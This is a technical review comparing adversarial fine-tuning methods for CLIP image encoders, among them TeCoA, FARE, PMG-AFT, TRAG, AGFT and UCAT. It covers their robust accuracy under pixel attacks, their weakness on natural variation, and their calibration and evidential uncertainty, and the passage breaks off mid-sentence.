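*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the training images matter. It compares PMG-AFT, fine-tuned on ImageNet, with AdvFLYP, which uses images and captions from the web. Under 10 steps of PGD at 1/255, PMG-AFT had 39.42% accuracy on ImageNet and AdvFLYP had 31.15%. But on four datasets that use ImageNet's classes with different kinds of images, such as drawings, PMG-AFT averaged 19.66% and AdvFLYP 20.64%. PMG-AFT's class texts covered all of these datasets, so its advantage on ImageNet must have depended largely on the images.

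Part of the accuracy loss comes from fine-tuning on a narrow dataset rather than from training on attacked images. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on unaltered TinyImageNet images, its accuracy on TinyImageNet rose by about 2.6 points, but its average over 16 datasets fell by about five points, from 59.98% to 54.76%. TeCoA, which trains on attacked images, lowered the average by about another eight points, to 46.99%. Adversarial fine-tuning also moved the encoder's weights further from their original values than ordinary fine-tuning did.

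### Matching features against matching predictions

Cui and colleagues analyse the difference between these two kinds of guidance in the October 2026 paper that introduces their method, TRAG (Textual Response-Aware Guidance). They define the drift of an image's embedding as $\Delta = v_\theta(x') - v_0(x)$. The drift changes the image's similarity to text $k$ by $t_k\cdot\Delta$ and the gap between its similarities to classes $i$ and $j$ by $(t_i-t_j)\cdot\Delta$.

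Feature matching, as in FARE, penalises $\|\Delta\|^2$ (if the embeddings have length one). It weights all directions equally, so it penalises a drift from "dog" towards "wolf" as much as an equally long drift that changes no relevant similarity. The penalty therefore limits harmful drift in any direction, but it also limits changes that would do no harm.

For prediction matching, they consider the divergence between the original model's probabilities on the unaltered image, $p$, and the new model's probabilities on the attacked one. For a small drift, it is approximately

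$$\frac{1}{4\tau^2}\sum_{i,j} p_i\,p_j\,\big[(t_i-t_j)\cdot\Delta\big]^2.$$

This penalty depends only on changes in the gaps between candidate classes. It weights each pair by the product of their probabilities, which is tiny unless both classes are plausible. At a temperature of 0.01, CLIP often gives one class nearly all the probability, so matching its predictions hardly limits small drifts. For an image with two candidate classes, a drift that narrows the gap between their similarities by 0.01 produces an exact divergence of about 0.11 if CLIP started at 73% confidence, but only 0.005 if it started at 99.3%. PMG-AFT takes the divergence in the opposite direction and uses the attacked image as its reference. Changing the reference image affects the approximation, but reversing the direction does not, as Cui and colleagues show.

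They also measured how evenly each penalty weights the 512 dimensions, on a scale where 1 means all dimensions count equally. Prediction matching over the ImageNet classes averaged 0.026, as if it covered about 13 of them.

TRAG is meant to cover more directions than prediction matching while still favouring those that carry meaning. To find these directions, the researchers use the original text encoder to calculate how the text embedding of each of the 1,000 ImageNet class names would move if the numbers representing the name's words changed slightly. They assume that related meanings are likely to differ along the directions with the largest movements, so they give those directions the largest weights. According to a theorem, weighting each direction in proportion to the typical size of its movement gives the lowest average worst-case error for a fixed total weight, under their model of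 these changes.

For each training image, TRAG then averages the 1,000 sets of weights, counting most heavily the names that the original CLIP considers close to the unaltered image. The result is a matrix $M_x$, and the full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{TeCoA}} + \lambda\,\Delta^{\top} M_x\,\Delta.$$

If $M_x$ were the identity matrix, the second term would be plain feature matching. The theorem doesn't show that small changes to a name's representation resemble the differences between real classes, so the evidence for TRAG is its experimental results.

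### Accuracy at budgets from 1/255 to 4/255

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with each method and tested it on ImageNet and 15 other datasets. They attacked each model with AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, running each for 20 steps. The first version uses the cross-entropy loss, and the second uses a targeted form of the ratio of logit differences. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly before the attack and after both versions. This test is weaker than the full AutoAttack, and *Robust CLIP* ran the same two versions for 100 steps each. Even so, the second loss makes it hard for a model to pass the test just by being extremely confident.

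The original CLIP averaged 65.60% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.35% under attack at 2/255. Each cell in the table gives average accuracy on unaltered images, then under attack, for a model trained and tested at the same budget.

| Method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TeCoA | 56.31 / 38.43 | 49.20 / 26.33 | 42.87 / 18.87 | 37.45 / 13.95 |
| PMG-AFT | 59.58 / 42.72 | 54.08 / 31.99 | 46.29 / 22.63 | 42.01 / 17.59 |
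| FARE | 61.90 / 38.66 | 57.09 / 29.34 | 52.46 / 22.80 | 47.74 / 17.88 |
| TGA-ZSR | 58.37 / 37.66 | 52.57 / 29.32 | 47.72 / 23.16 | 43.86 / 18.71 |
| AGFT | 60.94 / 43.18 | 56.35 / 33.60 | 52.54 / 26.55 | 48.97 / 21.41 |
| TRAG | 63.66 / 44.39 | 59.60 / 35.09 | 56.35 / 28.12 | 54.55 / 22.18 |

AGFT, an earlier method from largely the same team, trains on a softened version of the original model's predictions instead of the labels.

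A larger perturbation budget makes the attack stronger, and training against it lowers accuracy on unaltered images more. When the budget rises from 1/255 to 4/255, the drop in accuracy on unaltered images grows from 9 points to 28 with TeCoA and from 2 to 11 with TRAG. Robust accuracy falls by half or more with every method, and even TRAG classifies only 22% of attacked images correctly at 4/255.

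TRAG has the best average in every column, and chance variation between training runs doesn't explain its lead. Over five runs at 2/255, the standard deviations of its two averages were 0.02 and 0.04 points. But the averages include ImageNet, the fine-tuning dataset, where TRAG does unusually well. Without ImageNet, its lead over FARE on unaltered images at 2/255 shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.7, and its lead over AGFT under attack shrinks from 1.5 points to 1.0.

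The elaborate choice of directions also contributes less than the table suggests. When the researchers replaced TRAG's penalty with plain feature matching and kept the rest of their set-up, the averages at 2/255 were 58.69% on unaltered images and 34.44% under attack. The robust accuracy is 5.1 points above FARE's and only 0.65 below TRAG's. Most of TRAG's advantage over FARE therefore comes from combining feature matching with TeCoA's loss, and perhaps from training for five epochs instead of two. Prediction matching in the same set-up was slightly more robust than feature matching (34.91%) but much less accurate on unaltered images (54.81%). Assigning TRAG's weights to the wrong class names lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on unaltered images and 0.3 under attack.

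Each method also has settings that trade one accuracy for the other. In TRAG, a larger $\lambda$ raises accuracy on unaltered images and lowers it under attack. For TeCoA and FARE, the main setting is the training budget, and *Robust CLIP* tested models at budgets other than the one they had trained for. These are the averages over its 13 other datasets with a ViT-L/14:

| Method and training budget | Unaltered | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
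| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

Training TeCoA at 4/255 helps only if the attacker also has a 4/255 budget. Against a 2/255 attack, it lowers accuracy on both attacked and unaltered images. Training FARE at 4/255 raises its accuracy under both attacks but lowers it by six points on unaltered images.

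FARE's half-point lead in the last column comes almost entirely from PCAM, the two-class set of tissue images. The FARE model scored 50.0% on unaltered PCAM images and 50.2% under both attacks. It would get such scores if it gave the same answer to nearly every image, which would make it robust on PCAM but useless. Without PCAM, TeCoA and FARE both average about 31% at 4/255.

### How much the fine-tuning dataset matters

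Wang and colleagues changed only the fine-tuning dataset, from TinyImageNet to CIFAR-100, which has half as many classes. Average robust accuracy fell from 31.95% to 26.06% for PMG-AFT and from about 27% to about 21% for TeCoA. A clean test of TinyImageNet against full ImageNet would also need to change only the dataset.

For TinyImageNet against ImageNet, the comparison has to go across papers. Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AGFT*, fine-tuned the same two methods on ImageNet. Both papers used a budget of 1/255, and the cells again give accuracy on unaltered images and then under attack:

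| Fine-tuning data | Attack | CLIP | TeCoA | PMG-AFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyImageNet | PGD, 10 steps | 59.98 / 17.38 | 46.99 / 26.96 | 55.71 / 31.95 |
| ImageNet | PGD, 20 steps | 66.20 / 6.24 | 56.93 / 38.51 | 59.23 / 41.66 |

The attack in the second row was evidently stronger, since it did more damage to the original CLIP. The models fine-tuned on ImageNet were still about ten points more robust, so the larger dataset probably helps a good deal. The test sets differed, so the exact gain is uncertain. On unaltered images, compared with CLIP in the same row, TeCoA lost fewer points with ImageNet than with TinyImageNet (9 versus 13), but PMG-AFT lost more (7 versus 4).

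The original CLIP's 17.38% in the first row suggests that the attack was too weak. Under AutoAttack, Wang and colleagues got 1.74% for CLIP, 10.33% for TeCoA and 17.91% for PMG-AFT. PMG-AFT kept its lead, but the 10-step attack had overstated the robust accuracy of all three models by 14 to 17 points.

The dataset can also change which method looks best. Yu and colleagues reported that TGA-ZSR, fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, improved robust accuracy by 9.58 points over the best earlier method. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* notes that the same set-up does worse when applied to ImageNet. In the AGFT paper's ImageNet comparison, TGA-ZSR's robust accuracy was 40.84%, slightly below PMG-AFT's. In the TRAG paper's comparison at 1/255, TGA-ZSR had the lowest robust accuracy of all the fine-tuned models.

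Two teams' versions of the same method can differ even with the same fine-tuning data and budget. PMG-AFT's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images at 1/255 is 53.57% in the AGFT paper and 66.66% in the TRAG paper, while TeCoA's is nearly the same in both, at 63.50% and 63.76%. A lead of a few points over PMG-AFT therefore means little unless the reader knows which settings were used.

Fine-tuning on captioned web images instead of ImageNet does not necessarily improve accuracy or robustness. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 separately on ImageNet and on CC3M, a set of captioned web images, using the same number of training samples. FARE gives the fairest comparison because it doesn't use text, so only the images changed. Switching from ImageNet to CC3M lowered its average accuracy from 60.28% to 59.37% on unaltered images and from 32.69% to 30.14% under attack. The 16 test sets include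 ImageNet and two of its variants, which favours the ImageNet model. The other methods mostly lost robustness too, but for several of them the loss function also changed, from using class names to using captions.

### Adversarial training from the start

If fine-tuning on a narrow dataset causes much of the damage, one remedy is to train on attacked images during pretraining, when the data are still broad. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Double Visual Defense* with DataComp-1B, a web collection of about a billion image-text pairs. They trained a text encoder on unaltered data, froze it, and then trained the image encoder to match each attacked image to its own caption among all the captions in the batch. To save computation, they began training with small images and a 2-step PGD attack and ended with larger images and a 4-step attack.

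They compared the resulting model, ΔCLIP, with the fine-tuned models from *Robust CLIP*. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images and then under attack at 4/255:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.1 / 35.7 | 32.5 / 2.1 | 80.1 / 36.7 | 47.6 / 9.7 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.5 / 17.4 | 40.6 / 1.2 | 85.5 / 25.9 | 53.4 / 4.7 |
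| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 74.9 / 42.5 | 19.8 / 3.0 | 74.4 / 41.9 | 39.6 / 13.1 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.8 / 35.4 | 23.7 / 2.6 | 80.2 / 40.7 | 43.9 / 9.7 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 / 60.0 | 46.1 / 21.6 | 91.3 / 81.5 | 63.3 / 42.9 |

ΔCLIP is 17.5 points more accurate on attacked ImageNet images than the best fine-tuned model, even though ΔCLIP was not fine-tuned on ImageNet. Its advantage is larger on the other datasets. On ImageNet-R, its accuracy under attack is slightly higher than the clean accuracy of either model fine-tuned at 4/255.

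The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial pretraining, because ΔCLIP also has a larger encoder (ViT-H/14 rather than ViT-L/14), takes larger images and was trained on more data, with half of the captions written by a model. It was also trained to write captions. Isolating the effect would require a control in which the same model is pretrained on unaltered images and then fine-tuned with FARE or TeCoA.

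Most researchers prefer adversarial fine-tuning because it takes less computation than adversarial pretraining. Wang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training, and pretraining is already computationally intensive. Fine-tuning a ViT-B/32 with either TeCoA or TRAG takes about four hours on two consumer graphics cards.

### Robust models on natural variation

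*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, April 2026) found that models trained to withstand deliberate pixel changes mostly handled odd or difficult photographs worse. The audit tested 22 vision-language models, including three of OpenAI's CLIP models, four FARE models and two TeCoA models. None of the tests used the kind of pixel attack that FARE and TeCoA models are trained to withstand.

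One test was ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Another used pictures of objects with the wrong written label attached, so a cat might carry a sign reading "dog". A third used generated pictures of animals, with prompts that a search algorithm had evolved until the pictures fooled a classifier. One such prompt described dogs in clothes on a foggy day.

The robust models did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of these tests, but were comparable on ImageNet itself. As a group, they scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on real photographs with misleading labels. Jia and colleagues also tested the encoders on outlining objects and answering questions about images, and concluded that robustness to pixel attacks does not carry over well to natural variation.

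The audit covers three ordinary and six robust CLIP models, so it can't compare each robust model with its own original. *Double Visual Defense* allows that comparison because its fine-tuned models all started from OpenAI's ViT-L/14. The original model scores 70.8% on ImageNet-A and 68.9% on ObjectNet. After fine-tuning at 2/255, FARE scores 40.6% and 53.4%, and TeCoA scores 32.5% and 47.6%. Training at 4/255 lowers all four figures further. On ImageNet-V2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's, TeCoA at 2/255 scores 70.5% against the original's 69.8%, so testing only on ImageNet-like photographs would not reveal these losses.

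### Confidence after adversarial fine-tuning

None of these comparisons includes calibration error. The main papers on FARE, PMG-AFT and TRAG and the April 2026 audit report accuracy but not ECE or any similar measure. In the AGFT paper, Cui and colleagues use "calibration" to mean applying a temperature to the training target, not comparing confidence with accuracy.

The closest available measurement is in the TRAG paper. Cui and colleagues calculated how far each fine-tuned model's class probabilities had moved from those of the original CLIP on the unaltered image, using $\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_\theta)$ and a temperature of 0.01 throughout. They also counted how many of the original model's correct answers survived an attack on the fine-tuned model at 2/255. The averages cover 15 datasets, without ImageNet:

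| Method | Divergence, unaltered images | Divergence, attacked images | Correct answers kept under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TeCoA | 0.866 | 1.503 | 34.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 0.662 | 1.183 | 42.6% |
| FARE | 0.433 | 1.187 | 39.7% |
| TGA-ZSR | 0.886 | 1.592 | 36.7% |
| AGFT | 1.167 | 1.500 | 45.0% |
| TRAG | 0.453 | 0.995 | 46.3% |

All of these shifts are large compared with the two-class example above, where a fall in confidence from 73% to 50% produced a divergence of only 0.11. The table also shows that accuracy is a poor guide to how much the probabilities have changed. AGFT keeps nearly as many correct answers as TRAG, but its probabilities on unaltered images have moved more than twice as far. AGFT's softened training target has probably made it less confident, though the divergence alone does not show whether confidence rose or fell.

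A small divergence would not guarantee good calibration either. At 2/255, TeCoA lowers average accuracy on unaltered images from 65.60% to 49.20%, so its mean confidence would have to fall by about 16 points to keep the gap between confidence and accuracy the same. Confidence would have to fall further on attacked images. TRAG's accuracy on these is only 35%, so if its mean confidence were still 65%, close to CLIP's accuracy on unaltered images, its ECE would be at least 0.30.

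## Training objectives that control confidence as well as accuracy

Most of the fine-tuning methods compared so far are designed to improve accuracy, and any change in the model's confidence is a by-product. Some newer training losses act on confidence directly. Lu and colleagues' UCAT is designed to preserve both the overall size of CLIP's similarities and the gaps between them. AGFT softens the predictions that the robust model learns to reproduce, and Confidence-Aware Weighting changes how much each training image counts.

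### What a comparison of probabilities leaves out

If an attack lowers an image's similarities to "dog", "wolf" and "fox" from 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 to 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the differences between them stay the same, so the class probabilities don't change. A loss that compares the probabilities before and after the attack is therefore zero, even though the attacked image now fits all three texts about as badly as the lorry in the first section, which CLIP labelled "dog" with 98% confidence.

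Lu and colleagues argue that the size of the similarities carries information about reliability, and that CLIP's pre-training gives this size a meaning it lacks in an ordinary classifier. CLIP's training objective offers some support for this. Half of the objective is picking the right text for each image, and adding a constant to all of one image's similarities doesn't affect that half. The other half is picking the right image for each text. If a photograph of a lorry had a similarity of 0.30 to "a photo of a dog", it would compete with the photographs of dogs in the batch, so training pushes its similarity down.

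The level of an image's similarities is therefore meaningful relative to other images, but it has no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every similarity in the batch changes neither half of the objective.

### UCAT's Dirichlet reading of CLIP

To keep track of size, Lu and colleagues replace CLIP's single list of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution over possible lists. The distribution has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ per class, and these parameters sum to $\alpha_0$. The average probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, while $\alpha_0$ controls how tightly the lists cluster around that average. With two classes, the values (2, 2) and (200, 200) both give each class an average probability of 50%, but the standard deviation is 22 percentage points for the first and 2.5 for the second.

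In evidential deep learning, the family of methods that UCAT builds on, $\alpha_k$ stands for the evidence in favour of class $k$. Lu and colleagues compute it from the similarity $s_k = v\cdot t_k$:

$$\alpha_k = \exp\!\left(\frac{s_k+1}{\tau'}\right), \qquad \tau' = 0.07.$$

A cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so adding 1 makes the exponent non-negative and every $\alpha_k$ at least 1. Lu and colleagues want this limit because the uncertainty formulas become unstable near zero, and because a Dirichlet distribution with values below 1 favours near-certain lists even when there is little evidence. The average is

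$$\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0} = \frac{e^{1/\tau'}\,e^{s_k/\tau'}}{\sum_j e^{1/\tau'}\,e^{s_j/\tau'}} = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau'}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau'}},$$

which is CLIP's softmax at a temperature of $\tau'$. Setting $\tau'$ to 0.01 reproduces the released model's probabilities exactly, while 0.07 gives much softer ones.

The exact match with the softmax does not fully support Lu and colleagues' conclusion from it that CLIP's original training implicitly optimises a Dirichlet model of evidence. Multiplying every $\alpha_k$ by the same number changes the total evidence but leaves the average unchanged, so the match cannot determine that total. The added 1 has this effect, because it multiplies every $\alpha_k$ by $e^{1/0.07}$, or about 1.6 million.

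With this distribution, Lu and colleagues split uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty (AU), which comes from ambiguity between classes, is the average entropy of the lists that the distribution describes. Epistemic uncertainty (EU), which comes from a lack of evidence, depends only on the total and the number of classes $K$:

$$\mathrm{AU} = \psi(\alpha_0+1)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\,\psi(\alpha_k+1), \qquad \mathrm{EU} = \frac{K}{\alpha_0+K}.$$

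Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. The formulas give these values for the dog and the lorry:

| Image | Similarities | Total evidence | EU | Total without the added 1 | EU without the added 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 201 million | 0.000000015 | 126 | 0.02 |
| Lorry | 0.12, 0.08, 0.07 | 18 million | 0.00000016 | 11 | 0.21 |

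A similarity of 0.30 alone gives evidence of about 116 million. The lorry image has eleven times the epistemic uncertainty of the dog image, so the two are ranked correctly, but both values are practically zero. Taken literally, the distribution for the dog image puts the probability of "dog" at 57.8%, give or take 0.0035 percentage points. AU also adds nothing new, since it differs from the ordinary entropy at a temperature of 0.07 by about five billionths.

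The last two columns show how much the added 1 matters. Since CLIP's similarities usually lie between about 0.1 and 0.3, the evidence would normally exceed 1 without it. Omitting the 1 would give the same class probabilities and much more usable epistemic uncertainty values.

### Softplus and two temperatures

Lu and colleagues change the formulas when they measure uncertainty, because the raw values are numerically unstable and epistemic uncertainty can shrink to almost zero. They pass the exponent $h_k = (s_k+1)/\tau'$ through the softplus function, $\log(1+e^{h})$, which is almost equal to $h$ when $h$ is large. They also use a temperature of 0.07 for epistemic uncertainty and 0.01 for aleatoric uncertainty.

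The description does not make clear whether the exponential still follows the softplus. If it does, the result is $1+e^{h}$, which is no smaller than before. The step helps only if softplus replaces the exponential, in which case a similarity of 0.30 gives evidence of about 18.6 instead of 116 million.

According to Lu and colleagues, these changes alter the size of the uncertainty values but not their order, so AUROC is unaffected. That is true of the evidence for a single class, because both functions always increase. It is not true of a sum over classes. Take two images with three $h$-values each:

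| $h$-values | Total with exponentials | EU | Total with softplus | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 0, 0 | 22,028 | 0.00014 | 11.4 | 0.21 |
| 8, 8, 8 | 8,943 | 0.00034 | 24.0 | 0.11 |

The second image is more uncertain if the formula uses exponentials, while the first is more uncertain if it uses softplus. An $h$-value of 0 would require a similarity of −1, which CLIP rarely if ever produces, but the order can also change at realistic values. For example, an image with similarities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10 has more evidence than one with 0.20 for every class with exponentials, but less with softplus.

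The reason is that the two versions measure different things. An exponential gives most of the weight to the best-matching classes. With softplus, the total is practically the sum of the $h$-values, so

$$\mathrm{EU} \approx \frac{1}{1+(1+\bar s)/\tau'},$$

where $\bar s$ is the image's average similarity to all the candidate texts. For a list of 1,000 classes, one excellent match barely moves this average. The softplus version therefore mostly measures how close an image is to the whole list, which may still help to detect errors, but the Dirichlet derivation is no longer a reason to expect it.

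Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) changes too if the softplus step applies to it. At a temperature of 0.01, the $h$-values of the dog image are 130, 125 and 120. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, so AU is almost at its maximum even though CLIP classifies the image with 99.3% confidence.

Changing the temperature can also change how images rank by total evidence. When evidence is computed with exponentials, an image with similarities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10 has more total evidence than an image with 0.28 for all three classes at a temperature of 0.01, but less at 0.07. An AUROC computed with the modified formulas could therefore differ from one computed with the original formulas.

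Lu and colleagues compute ECE from the class probabilities. These depend on the temperature, although Lu and colleagues describe them as independent of it. In the dog example, the confidence is 99% at a temperature of 0.01 and 58% at 0.07. An ECE for UCAT is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature used.

### UCAT's loss

UCAT adds one term to TeCoA's cross-entropy on the attacked image $x'$:

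$$L_{\text{UCAT}} = L_{\text{TeCoA}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha')\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\big).$$

Here $\alpha'$ is the evidence from the attacked image and $\alpha$ the evidence from the unaltered one. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two Dirichlet distributions has an exact formula, with $\Gamma$ for the gamma function, which extends factorials to all positive numbers:

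$$\log\frac{\Gamma(\alpha'_0)}{\Gamma(\alpha_0)} + \sum_k \log\frac{\Gamma(\alpha_k)}{\Gamma(\alpha'_k)} + \sum_k(\alpha'_k-\alpha_k)\big(\psi(\alpha'_k)-\psi(\alpha'_0)\big).$$

It is zero only when the evidence for every class is the same in both images, so a perfect match would preserve the size of the evidence as well as the class probabilities, as Lu and colleagues intend.

Before the match is perfect, the two goals count very unequally. Write $p$ and $p'$ for the average class probabilities of the unaltered and the attacked image. When the evidence is large, replacing the gamma and digamma functions with their standard approximations reduces the formula to

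$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha')\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\big) \approx \alpha_0\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p').$$

The main part of the penalty is thus ordinary probability matching at a temperature of 0.07, multiplied by the unaltered image's total evidence. The attacked image's total evidence affects only much smaller terms. In the dog example, moving dog and wolf 0.01 closer together adds about 1.6 million to the penalty, while lowering all three similarities by 0.05, which halves the evidence, adds 0.33.

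These numbers cannot describe the training as it ran. Lu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to $10^5/\beta$ with $\beta = 2/e^{0.07}$, which makes $\lambda$ about 54,000, and they report that the two parts of the loss then contribute about equally. But a penalty in the millions multiplied by 54,000 would be far larger than the cross-entropy. They also describe $\beta$ as the upper bound of $h$, although their proof gives that bound as $2/\tau'$, or about 29, which would make $\lambda$ about 3,500.

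Training may have used the softplus version as well. Each of the two changes in the dog example would then add about 0.001 to the loss, and the loss would constrain the size of the evidence as well as the class probabilities. Anyone reproducing UCAT would first have to determine which version training used, because the printed formula and the softplus version are very different penalties.

UCAT's ablations also leave it unclear how much the Dirichlet form contributes. Matching Dirichlet distributions at a temperature of $\tau' = 0.07$ worked much better than matching softmax probabilities. But when Lu and colleagues lowered $\tau'$ to 0.01, CLIP's own temperature, accuracy fell to about the level of softmax matching. A useful control would be softmax matching at 0.07, with its weight tuned separately.

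The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters as well. Suppose the average probabilities already match and only the total evidence differs. The remaining penalty is approximately

$$\frac{K-1}{2}\left(\frac{\alpha_0}{\alpha'_0}-1+\log\frac{\alpha'_0}{\alpha_0}\right).$$

With three classes, the penalty is 6.7 when an attacked image has a tenth of the unaltered image's evidence and 1.4 when it has ten times as much. UCAT's order therefore penalizes too little evidence more than too much, which is surprising in a method meant to prevent false certainty. Reversing the order would swap the two penalties.

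It also matters which model supplies $\alpha$, and the formula fits two readings. Lu and colleagues describe the target as the original clean distribution, with semantics from pre-training, which suggests a frozen copy of CLIP. But they also describe a single trainable image encoder that processes both the clean and the attacked image, which suggests that the target changes during training.

A frozen copy provides the original evidence as a fixed reference point. Without one, the penalty only keeps the two images consistent with each other, so the evidence for both could drift together. The cross-entropy would not prevent this, because it does not change when all of an image's similarities shift by the same amount.

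### AGFT softens the target

AGFT (Alignment-Guided Fine-Tuning) leaves out the correct labels altogether. The target is the frozen original model's prediction for the unaltered image, softened by a ratio $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$q_k = \frac{\exp(\gamma\, v_0(x)\cdot t_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\gamma\, v_0(x)\cdot t_j/\tau)}, \qquad L_{\text{AGFT}} = -\sum_k q_k \log\frac{\exp(v_\theta(x')\cdot t_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(v_\theta(x')\cdot t_j/\tau)}.$$

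The attack used during training is designed to increase this same loss. Because the original CLIP classifies only about 60% of ImageNet images correctly, AGFT also trains the new model to reproduce many wrong answers, along with the original model's uncertainty about them.

Cui and colleagues soften the target because CLIP's predictions reflect both how an image relates to the various texts and how confident the model is. They want to keep the relations but not the confidence, which may not suit a model whose features are changing. They call this softening "distribution consistency calibration".

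The training command in the code that Cui and colleagues released multiplies the new model's similarities by 180 and uses a ratio of 0.4. The target therefore comes from the original similarities multiplied by 72, compared with the usual 100. If the new model matched its target perfectly, its similarities would satisfy

$$v_\theta(x')\cdot t_k = \gamma\, v_0(x)\cdot t_k + \text{constant},$$

so every gap between two classes would shrink to 40% of its original size. The paper's measurements agree closely with this prediction. On unaltered images, the largest similarity exceeds the average one by 0.075 in the original CLIP and by 0.029 in AGFT, which is 39% as much.

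Smaller gaps mean lower confidence at any fixed temperature. Cui and colleagues measured the mean confidence of several models but do not state which images they used. The table sets it beside average accuracy on their 15 datasets, with a 20-step PGD attack at 1/255:

| Model | Confidence, unaltered | Accuracy, unaltered | Confidence, attacked | Accuracy, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
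| CLIP | 63.5% | 66.2% | not reported | 6.2% |
| TeCoA | 54.2% | 56.9% | 50.7% | 38.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 53.8% | 59.2% | 49.9% | 41.7% |
| TGA-ZSR | 60.0% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 40.8% |
| AGFT | 23.7% | 61.4% | 20.8% | 46.6% |

If the confidence figures cover the same 15 datasets, AGFT is underconfident by 38 percentage points on unaltered images and by 26 on attacked ones, and its average ECE must be at least that large in each case. The result would barely change if the figures covered only ImageNet, since AGFT's accuracy there is 60.1% without an attack. The other three robust models are overconfident by 8 to 17 points on attacked images, but their confidence is much closer to their accuracy on unaltered ones.

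A training step with "calibration" in its name therefore produced the model whose confidence is furthest from its accuracy. The paper uses the word only for adjusting the training target, and the step is meant to improve accuracy, so this result does not contradict the paper. UCAT's name could mislead in the same way, because its loss also does not compare the model's confidence with its accuracy.

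AGFT's underconfidence may be easy to correct. If the gaps between similarities have shrunk to 40% of their original size, multiplying them by 250 instead of 100 would restore the original sharpness without changing any answers. But if the model's confidence on attacked images then matched the original CLIP's 63.5%, it would be too high, because the model's accuracy on them is only 46.6%. A single temperature can work for both clean and attacked images only if attacks also shrink the gaps by the right amount.

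### Weighting the images that are easiest to fool

Naghavian and Tavassolipour (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting*, start from the observation that some images keep their label under an attack while others lose it easily. Earlier methods for CLIP count both kinds equally. Their loss gives more weight to the second kind:

$$L_{\text{CAW}} = L_{\text{TeCoA}} + 2\,(1-p'_y)\,\mathrm{KL}(P'\,\|\,P_0) + \|v_\theta(x')-v_0(x')\|_2.$$

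Here, $P'$ is the new model's list of probabilities for the attacked image, $p'_y$ is the probability it gives to the correct class, and $P_0$ is the frozen model's list for the unaltered image. The divergence has a weight of 0.1 when the correct class has a probability of 0.9 under attack, and a weight of 0.95 when that probability falls to 0.05.

Naghavian and Tavassolipour call $p'_y$ the confidence, so their "uncertain" examples include many that are not uncertain in the usual sense. When an attack makes CLIP label a dog "wolf" with 99.3% confidence, $p'_y$ is 0.007 and the weight is almost 1. The high weight is useful for calibration because confident errors are the most harmful.

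The published formulas for these probabilities leave out the temperature. With 200 classes and embeddings of length one, every class would then have a probability of around 0.5%, and all the weights would be about 0.99. The method can only distinguish between images if the code divides the similarities by a low temperature, as CLIP normally does.

Naghavian and Tavassolipour put the attacked image's probabilities first in the divergence because this order gives a large penalty when the new model assigns a high probability to a class that the original considered very unlikely. Suppose the original model gives dog, wolf and fox probabilities of 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001, and the new model gives 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 for the attacked image. The divergence is 1.46 in their order and 0.35 in the opposite one. Their order also gave better robustness in their experiments.

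The last term keeps the new model's embedding of the attacked image close to the frozen model's. FARE instead uses the unaltered image as its reference. The last term shares PMG-AFT's weakness early in training, when an attack fools both models.

None of these terms makes confidence match accuracy. Naghavian and Tavassolipour designed the weights to improve robust accuracy, and they present higher accuracy under AutoAttack and lower memory use as the method's main advantages. The method could improve or worsen calibration. Concentrating on confident errors may reduce them, but the cross-entropy also rewards higher confidence on training images that the model already classifies correctly.

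Another limit of all three methods is that their targets come from unaltered images, so a perfect match would give an attacked image the same uncertainty as the original. This works if the model also still classifies the image correctly. If attacks reduce its accuracy more than its confidence, the model is still overconfident. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, described earlier for ordinary classifiers, avoids this problem but does not try to classify attacked images correctly.

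### Can evidence measure what a model does not know?

Evidential methods also face a more general objection. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as a model learns more about a kind of image. For the total $\alpha_0$ to measure it, training would have to raise $\alpha_0$ when there are many relevant examples and keep it low when there are few. But a training example contains only an image and a label, which don't show how certain the model should be about its own probabilities.

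The common loss $-\log(\alpha_y/\alpha_0)$ illustrates the problem. It depends only on the average probability, so any total evidence fits the data equally well. Another option is to average the cross-entropy over the whole Dirichlet distribution, which gives

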